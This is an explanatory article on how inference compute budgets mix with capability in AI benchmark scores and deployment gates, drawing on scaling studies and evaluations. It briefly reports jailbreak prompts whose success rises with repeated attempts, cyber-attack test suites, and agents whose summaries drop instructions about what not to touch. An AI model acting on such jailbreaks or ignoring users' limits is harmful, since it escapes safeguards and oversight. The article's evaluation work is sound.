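# Deciding AI deployment from benchmark scores that mix capability with inference compute

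## What a benchmark score measures, and the decisions based on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and an AI system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Companies use these scores to choose which system to buy, developers use them to decide whether a new system is ready for release, and safety teams and governments use them to judge whether a system has become dangerous. The score depends on both the system's ability and how much computation the tester lets it spend on each task. As a result, one system can get different scores under different computation limits, and two systems of quite different ability can get the same score.

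### Scores, budgets and protocols

Most of these systems are large language models. Training fixes the numbers inside a model once. The trained model then reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. Every token takes some computation. Inference compute, also known as test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question or do a task. People measure it in tokens, dollars or time.

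Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In their example, MNIST, the problem is to identify the digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is accuracy. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test. An employer who looks at an intelligence test score cares about something beyond the test, and needs extra assumptions to infer it from the score. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement and assumptions together imply an inference. The most modest inference is from performance on the test tasks to performance on new tasks of the same kind. It holds if the test items are independent of the model (for instance, it did not train on them), the items are drawn independently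 from one population, and there are enough of them.

A typical digit recogniser does about the same arithmetic on every image, so testers could leave inference compute out of the list of assumptions. But a language model may write a hundred words before it answers, or a hundred thousand. So even when all three conditions hold, its score can be used to predict only how it will do on new tasks at the compute budget the tester allowed.

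The test budget is the most inference compute a system may spend per task during an evaluation. The deployment budget is what real users, including malicious ones, will spend per task. The two can differ. If the test budget is too small, a model can seem unable to do a task because the limit cut off its response before the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this mistake first among its warnings about evaluation.

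Published test budgets differ greatly, and evaluators have stated them variously as output tokens, numbers of turns or hours of elapsed time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) converts them to total tokens. A typical limit was about 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to about 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

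The budget is one part of the protocol, which also covers tools, the number of attempts, feedback, and how the final answer is chosen. (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "protocol" more broadly, for "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation".) These other conditions matter even when the budget is the same. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers up to 999 times. After each submission, they told the model whether its answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. A model told that its answer is wrong can keep searching, but without that feedback it has to judge when to stop.

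This became pressing with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model in September, showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising smoothly with the time the model spent thinking. On that exam, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a consensus among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. In December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, which differed from the version released later. The preview scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took roughly 172 times the compute. Only the cheaper run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and ARC Prize made efficiency a required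 part of every reported result. The compute budget is now an ordinary product setting. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for that model, from low to max. Compute still varies within a level, because the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones, according to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*.

### One score from two inputs

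For a given benchmark, with the other test conditions held fixed and luck left aside, write the score as

s = f(θ, c)

where θ (theta) stands for the model's underlying capability and c for the inference compute it may spend per task. The score rises with θ and, up to a point, with c. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, so that f(θ, c) = θ + 15 × log₁₀(c / 100,000). In this toy case θ is simply the score at 100,000 tokens. Take a weaker model with θ = 30 and a stronger one with θ = 60.

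| Tokens per task | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 million | 45 | 75 |
| 10 million | 60 | 90 |

Both models can have a reported score of 60. A reader who knows the budget behind that score can calculate θ, but without it, any θ from 30 to 60 fits some budget in the table. This matters to a buyer whose staff will spend 100,000 tokens per task, because at that budget one model will still score 60 and the other will score 30.

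Real curves are less regular than this. They usually flatten at some point, and the effect of budget varies a great deal between benchmarks. But equal scores at unequal spending do occur in practice. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the testing firm's composite index, on par with the older GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in cost. At list prices, Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, so Sol used roughly three quarters as many tokens, and most of the saving came from the lower price.

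### Three things people call capability

Sometimes "capability" means the score at one budget, such as 60 at 100,000 tokens. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls this kind of testing performance-oriented and contrasts it with capability-oriented testing, which tries to infer the hidden factors that make systems score differently. Performance-oriented testing is easier and requires fewer assumptions, but it answers a narrower question.

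The word can also mean the whole capability curve, which is a system's score as a function of inference compute under a stated protocol. Each model's column in the table is a sketch of one. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from individual attempts. If an attempt first reaches its best score after κ tokens, it counts as zero at every budget below κ and as that best score from κ onward:

S(t) = best score if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

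The curve is the average of S(t) over all attempts. It can never fall, because each attempt is scored on its best answer so far, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. In runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. So a curve means little unless the reader knows how the scored answer was chosen.

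A curve's plateau is the part where more compute adds almost nothing. In its post *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) advises treating a score as a lower bound whenever the curve is still rising where testing stops. The institute regards the curve itself as the model's capability and any single score as a reading from it.

The third meaning is the single number θ, which represents how able a model is apart from the budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a related idea from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Failing a task therefore doesn't necessarily mean the system lacks the capability. That seems right for the response that hit its token limit, but it leaves open how much computation counts as trying, which matters a lot for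 reasoning models.

Statisticians estimate numbers like θ with item response theory, a method from educational testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the method models people's answers using the test-taker's underlying ability and each question's difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the ability and b is the difficulty. The formula has no term for compute, so anyone who applies it to language models has to account for the compute budget some other way.

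According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across evaluation settings, including levels of thinking effort. It then estimates model abilities and benchmark difficulties together, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Across 53 models, the index correlates at 0.93 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. This is decent evidence that one number captures much of the difference between models. But because the index discards the lower-scoring settings, we can't tell from it whether the models would rank in the same order with a different inference budget.

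θ can exist only if a model with higher θ scores higher at every budget, at least until both models reach the top of the scale. The two toy models meet this condition because they are 30 points apart in every row. If one model leads at small budgets and another at large ones, their capability curves cross and no single number can rank them.

### Gates, reports and monotone rules

Benchmark scores influence decisions about AI systems. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, opened its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment. The draft addresses organisations that deploy AI systems as well as those that build and test them, and mentions procurement among the decisions that good evaluation should inform.

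A quality gate is a rule that approves a system for use when its score is high enough. A hospital might accept a tool for summarising patient records only if it scores at least 60 on a test of such summaries. A hazard gate is a rule that restricts a system, or requires safeguards, when its score on a dangerous ability is high enough. A developer might withhold a model from the public once it can break into a certain share of simulated computer networks. A reporting rule requires the developer to notify a regulator or the public when a system scores above a cutoff, but the developer can keep offering the system.

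A mismatch between the test budget and the deployment budget causes different errors at quality gates and hazard gates. If the tester allows ten million tokens per task but the hospital will pay for only 100,000, a tool may pass the quality gate and then fail in daily use. For a hazard gate, a test budget that is too small is the greater concern, because a determined attacker may use far more compute than the tester did. A hazard gate also has no single correct deployment budget to match. McFadyen and colleagues call for results at both ends of the curve, the high end to show what well-funded actors could do and the low end to show what people with little money could do.

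The simplest rule at any of these gates is a single cutoff. A cutoff is a monotone rule, meaning that its decision never reverses as the score rises. Suppose the possible decisions are ordered, for example from least to most restrictive, and let d(s) be the decision at score s. The rule is monotone if d(s) ≤ d(s′) for every pair of scores with s < s′, or if d(s) ≥ d(s′) for every such pair. With only two possible decisions, a monotone rule that ever changes its decision must be a single cutoff. With more decisions, there can be several cutoffs. For example, a rule might require no special measures below 40, monitoring from 40, and restricted access from 70. A rule that approves systems scoring from 60 to 85 and sends anything higher back for review is not monotone. Such a rule can make sense, as when an examiner queries a suspiciously perfect paper.

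A higher score makes the quality gate more permissive and the hazard gate less so. If one programming benchmark were used for both, with approval at 60 or above and restriction at 80 or above, only systems scoring at least 60 but below 80 could go into unrestricted use. Each gate would still be monotone on its own, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

A cutoff on the score s is equivalent to a cutoff on capability θ if only capability affects the score, or if every system runs at the same known budget and the curves keep their order. When budgets vary, a rise from 60 to 80 may come from a better model or, in the toy example, from the same model with about twenty times the compute. The person deciding whether to deploy wants to know what the system will do at the deployment budget, but sees only the 80. Is a single cutoff on such a score still sensible, or should a higher score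 sometimes reverse the decision?

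## How extra inference compute raises a score

A tester who raises a model's token limit from one million to ten million also has to decide how the model may use the extra tokens. Some uses raise the score a lot, and others do nothing or lower it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes serial compute, which makes a single attempt longer, from parallel compute, which runs several independent attempts and then needs some way to choose among their answers.

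### Longer reasoning

The simplest serial method is to let the model write more reasoning before it answers, so that it can try more steps and check them. The gain is large at first and then shrinks. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *When More Thinking Hurts*, using two open models with 32 billion parameters each on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. To control the length, they added the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning if it stopped early, and forced it to answer when it reached the limit.

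| Tokens of reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-32B, % correct | s1-32B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

Both models scored highest at about 12,000 tokens. The researchers attributed the later decline to overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and abandons it. On one counting problem, R1 had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens but had changed it to 198 by 8,000. The best length also depended on difficulty. On a second set of problems, graded by level, scores were highest with about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

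The flattening in these results is more convincing than the fall. With 60 problems, each answer is worth 1.7 points, so R1's decline after 12,000 tokens amounts to half a problem and s1's to about one. For R1 between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, the paper also lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60, which doesn't fit a fall of 0.9 points.

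*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, though on tasks designed to produce that effect. In one task, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and adds irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. The researchers also drew five answers to each question from DeepSeek R1 and ranked them by length. Because this compares answers to the same question, the results can't be explained by harder questions getting longer answers. With five distracting statements in the prompt, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as the answers got longer. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

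An equation from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, helps to explain why easy problems suffer first. Suppose a model's first answer is right on a share q of tasks. Further work then corrects a fraction r of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − q) × r − q × d

which is positive only when q < r / (r + d). If r is 20% and d is 5%, a model that starts at 50% gains 7.5 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The capability curves that McFadyen and colleagues draw can't show such a loss, since they never fall.

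### Longer work with tools

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It issues a command, for example to run a program or search for a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Extra compute lets it repeat the loop more times. Each turn can bring in new information that reasoning alone cannot provide, such as an error message, so there is more reason to expect continued gains.

How much an agent gains from extra inference compute depends heavily on the model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models at three reasoning settings on 161 tasks, counting a task as passed only if the model succeeded in all three runs at a given setting. From the low setting to the high one, Gemini 3.1 Pro doubled its tool calls, and its score rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. GPT-5.4 made about 1.4 times as many calls, and its score rose from 57.8% to 60.2%, slightly below its 61.5% at the medium setting.

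More turns stop helping when they bring in nothing new. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, success rose with tokens at first and then flattened or declined. Many of the longest runs were spent on repeated exploration, noisy searches and failed repairs. This doesn't show that stopping sooner would have helped, since agents also spend longest on the tasks they find hardest. Raising the token limit is a cleaner test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) raised it from 2.5 million to 5 million on cybersecurity tasks, which added almost nothing. However, McFadyen and colleagues found newer models still gaining on such tasks at far larger budgets.

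### Summarising old context

A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. When a long agent run is about to exceed it, the software prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old history and restarts from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. It lets serial work continue beyond the limit of the context window, although the summary itself doesn't solve any part of the task.

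Summarising an agent's context works as long as the summary keeps what the agent needs. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The best summariser raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, from 49.0% to 55.5%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, forced compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every compaction point. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 or more. The samples were small, with three PaperBench papers and two runs for each setting.

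The researchers attribute the small effect to the benchmarks' design, which sets one fixed goal and lets the agent keep its work in files it can reread. Instructions that exist only in the conversation are more likely to be lost when it is summarized. ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, begins with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and the tenth omitted about two. In real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of users' requests for features but 37% of their instructions about what not to touch. An agent can therefore keep its benchmark score through many compactions and still be a poor choice for a company whose staff give it instructions during a task.

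### Submitting again

Some protocols let a model submit another answer after its first. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the first submission to the best one. It ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions from many fields. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it wasn't.

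The score stops rising when the model stops producing new answers. Ninety percent of the gain came within three submissions on FrontierMath and within 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. The test software ended a run after three near-identical answers in a row. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way.

The 9.3 points count the best submission, so a user who didn't know which one to trust would get less.

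### Many independent attempts

Parallel attempts each start from scratch. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. With one attempt per fault, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one attempt worked on 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The paper calls the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt "coverage", which is also known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

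For a single task the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If p = 0.5, at least one success in ten attempts is almost certain. The chance falls to 65% if p = 0.1 and 10% if p = 0.01. Reaching an even chance takes 7 attempts if p = 0.1 and 69 if p = 0.01. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. For example, Brown and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of small models, solved none of the problems in one programming set, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

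On any one task, the chance of success stays low at first, then climbs fairly quickly and levels off near 100%. Benchmark curves usually rise slowly and steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, because they average over tasks of varying difficulty. For example, an invented benchmark might have equal numbers of five kinds of task, from easy (p = 0.5) to nearly hopeless (p = 0.0001).

| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Benchmark average |
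|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The average rises by about 20 points for every tenfold increase in inference compute, although no single column rises that steadily. As scores on one kind of task near 100%, scores on the next begin to rise. The steady rise in the average comes from how difficulty is spread across the benchmark, and a different mix of tasks would give a curve with a different shape.

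Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The benchmark's overall shortfall from 100% shrinks more slowly, in proportion to k^−b for a constant b, if the number of tasks with single-attempt success rate p follows a matching power law as p approaches zero. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to make models break their safety rules. None of the prompts was very unlikely to work on Llama 3 8B, and the success rate against that model rose faster than a power law predicts.

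Predictions of a score at a larger budget must also account for how much difficulty varies between problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in a set called MATH 27% of the time on average. Putting p = 0.27 and k = 10 into the formula gives 96%, but the real figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) calculates which tasks benefit most from one more attempt. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, then after k attempts, one more raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^k. This gain is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so the tenth attempt helps most on tasks with p = 0.1. The model has probably solved easier tasks already and will probably fail much harder ones again. Extra attempts therefore raise a benchmark score most when many of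 the tasks are moderately difficult for that model and budget.

### Picking the right attempt

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is right. A user normally wants one answer, so something has to pick it. If a reliable checker exists, this is easy. A program called a proof checker can confirm a formal proof, and a programmer can run tests on code. The system tries until something passes, and its score follows coverage upwards. (Tests are not perfect, however. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.)

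Without a checker, a common method is to take the answer that appears most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With more attempts, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) approaches 100%, but so does the chance that the wrong answer wins the vote. Across a benchmark, voting levels off at roughly the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples on MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Of the three selection methods they tried (voting, scoring by a trained reward model, and a mix of the two), the one that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

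Learned judges have a ceiling too, and Iyengar gives an exact formula for it. Let the judge accept a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and let the system submit one of the accepted answers at random. The judge accepts any given attempt with probability A = tp + f(1 − p), and the system succeeds after k attempts with probability

(tp / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^k)

The second factor approaches 1 as k grows, so success can't exceed tp / A, the share of accepted answers that are right. A fairly good judge might accept 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On a task with p = 0.1, ten attempts then give a 51% success rate, and no number of attempts gives more than 67%. On a harder task with p = 0.01, the ceiling is 15%, because wrong attempts are so common that the judge accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

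Asking more judges may not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024) add that a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. When they accounted for that harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

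Someone trying to break into a computer network can see whether an attempt worked, so a hazard gate can use coverage as a reasonable guide to what an attacker with many tries could do. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records usually has no automatic way to tell a good summary from a bad one, so using coverage for its quality gate would greatly overstate how well the model would perform.

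McFadyen and colleagues also used coverage to test whether a fixed budget works better as one long attempt or as ten attempts a tenth as long. Splitting the budget into ten raised average coverage on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Software tasks need a long run before a model makes progress, and splitting helped on SWE-Bench Pro only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of the newest did worse with it on FrontierMath.

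### What five models gained in practice

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a system must submit a single result and the cost of every step counts, including choosing that result. Their October 2026 study covers 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line jobs. They fixed the set of tasks before running any tests. Five inexpensive models each made one ordinary attempt at each task, with up to 131,072 output tokens for a mathematics or programming answer. This baseline was generous, as it left room for solutions like the 94,834-token one that a model wrote in development, about eight times the length at which the two AIME models peaked.

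The researchers then allowed two or four times that budget. In mathematics and programming, the model made two attempts with the doubled budget. The researchers chose between them by a vote in mathematics and by the example tests printed with the problem in programming. In the larger protocols, the model either made three attempts and judged them itself, or criticised its answer and revised it. An agent's actions can't simply be undone, so on the workflows and command-line jobs the parallel protocols compared two or four plans and carried out one, and the revision protocol added a review every two steps. The table gives the average change from the ordinary run, in percentage points.

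| Tasks | Parallel, 2× budget | Parallel with a judge, 4× budget | Revision, 4× budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Only two models had room in their context windows for revision, and only three ran the parallel protocols on the command line. The budgets are also upper limits, and the models often used less.

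The loss in programming came mostly from the last step, in which a judge chose among three programs. Across the five models there were 500 sets of three, and 457 contained at least one program that worked, but the judge's choices gave 376 correct submissions. Often the judge returned no usable choice, and the system submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have given 437 correct submissions, turning the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6. Using the example tests instead of the judge would have given 453, at lower cost. So a score can fall as the budget rises because of a detail in the surrounding software, even when the model and its attempts are unchanged.

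The workflow results are even weaker evidence about the value of extra compute. MiniMax M2.5 failed at the planning stage on 159 of 160 tasks, before it could carry out a plan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the clearest real loss, completing 55 workflows with a review every two steps instead of 78.

Yang and colleagues also ran a stronger and more expensive model, Claude Opus 5.5, once on each task. In mathematics, it solved 57 of 60 problems at about 10 cents each. The best of the cheaper models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 46 at 5 cents each when run normally. With three attempts and a judge, it solved 52, at nearly 18 cents each at peak prices or 9 cents at half price.

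## How much scores change with the budget: the measurements

Yang and colleagues multiplied the budget by two or four. McFadyen and colleagues went much further, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run. Their June 2026 paper covers 12 models and seven benchmarks.

The main experiment tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same simple agent software on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, which consists of command-line jobs. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on its submissions and five without. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the software summarised the older part.

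The researchers added existing results from two of AISI's cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden string. It allows up to 50 million tokens per run. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and allows 100 million. The models had feedback in all of these runs.

The budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so the total grows much faster than the number of turns. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million, which is 34 times the tokens for five times the turns. A run of 10 million tokens is long, but the model writes only a fraction of those tokens.

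### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To measure what standard tests miss, the researchers first needed to know how much compute those tests allow. They partly had to guess, because 42 of the 61 sources they checked gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they converted time or turn limits into tokens using their own runs. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget (or the top of its range, if it had one) to the largest budget tested, with the spread across models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

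| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

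The average score rose from about 30% to 42% on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 51% to 62.5% on FrontierMath, where the gain amounts to 84 more successes in 720 runs. But the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a few that need long runs could account for most of the gain. The newer models may also have trained on some of these problems, which are public. On both benchmarks, the spread in gains was nearly as large as the average gain, with some models gaining very little and others 20 points or more.

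McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks would rise little beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for TerminalBench, where the score rose 1.3 points when the budget rose by only 37%. Relative to the increase in budget, that gain is nearly as steep as the one on FrontierMath.

Their own test for plateaus supports this reading. They counted a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget raised the score by less than 0.3 points (a slope below one point per tenfold increase). By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. The threshold is low, since two or three late successes among several hundred runs are enough to exceed it. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.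 Two models levelled off on The Last Ones, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

AISI's July post reports a much larger gain for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rising by about 25% as the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The difference comes mainly from the starting budgets. The paper starts at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench, which corresponds to the longest time limit on any task (3.3 hours, compared with a median of 15 minutes). For SWE-Bench Pro it starts at 16 million, which corresponds to the most generous turn limit in use. The post starts at 1 million, near the bottom of the usual range for both benchmarks, so its figure includes gains that count as normal testing in the paper.

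The starting budget can't explain the post's figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a gain of about 22% at up to 5 million tokens. If that gain is also measured from 1 million tokens, it covers only part of the range over which the paper found a gain of 11.9 points. If scores never fall as the budget grows, the gain over part of the range can't exceed the gain over all of it. The figures would agree if 22% is a relative increase, for example from 34% to 42%. The post may also describe a different set of models.

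### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models never solved (reach), succeeds more often on tasks they solved occasionally (reliability), or needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the limit (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues measured reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability as how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency as how many output tokens it needs to solve them. For each benchmark, they regressed each measure on the model's release date and task difficulty. The table gives the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest, at average difficulty.

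| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Capture the flag | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, both improved most on the harder tasks. Efficiency is harder to measure, because newer models also solve harder tasks, and those take more tokens. When the comparison included only the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model had solved, newer models used 60% fewer tokens instead of 75% fewer. On the other benchmarks where newer models had used fewer tokens, they also used fewer on the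 tasks that every model had solved.

If newer models mainly differ by solving hard tasks late in a long run, anyone who tracks progress at a small fixed budget will miss much of the improvement. But this pattern doesn't hold on every benchmark. The researchers measured how many points a model gains per tenfold increase in tokens once it has begun to solve tasks. Newer models gained more on the capture-the-flag tasks, where ranking models by release date gave almost the same order as ranking them by this gain. Newer models also usually gained more on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks, the gain had little or no relationship to release date.

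*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that curves have shifted upwards over time and that the largest useful budget has grown, but it finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Best answers, feedback and marking errors

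Because the curves credit each run with its best submission so far, McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs without feedback using only the first or last submission. Solve rates fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but this can be true only of the last submission, because the best submission in those runs beat the first by 12.7 points. Their findings about long runs and parallel attempts held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the drop on some benchmarks. Users will therefore probably see lower scores than the curves show, but similar benefits from a larger budget.

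Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where raising the budget above the usual level added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The lower figure is closer to real use, because someone who asks a model an expert question usually can't tell whether the answer is right. On FrontierMath the gains were almost the same, 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. The cybersecurity runs all had feedback, which is realistic for an attacker.

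Grading errors could also distort the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and the researchers had two stronger models regrade a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 22 of 184 right ones, so the reported scores are probably a little low.

HealthBench is more of a problem. GPT-4o-mini's errors there had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where full marks are 1, and were about as often too high as too low. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions. That is true of a plain average, but taking the best of several scores favours the ones that are too high. Among ten independent errors of this size, the largest would average about 0.37. The real bias is smaller because errors cluster on particular questions, but it still casts doubt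 on one of the largest effects in the paper, a 28-point rise on HealthBench from splitting the budget into ten attempts.

### Late successes on cyber tasks

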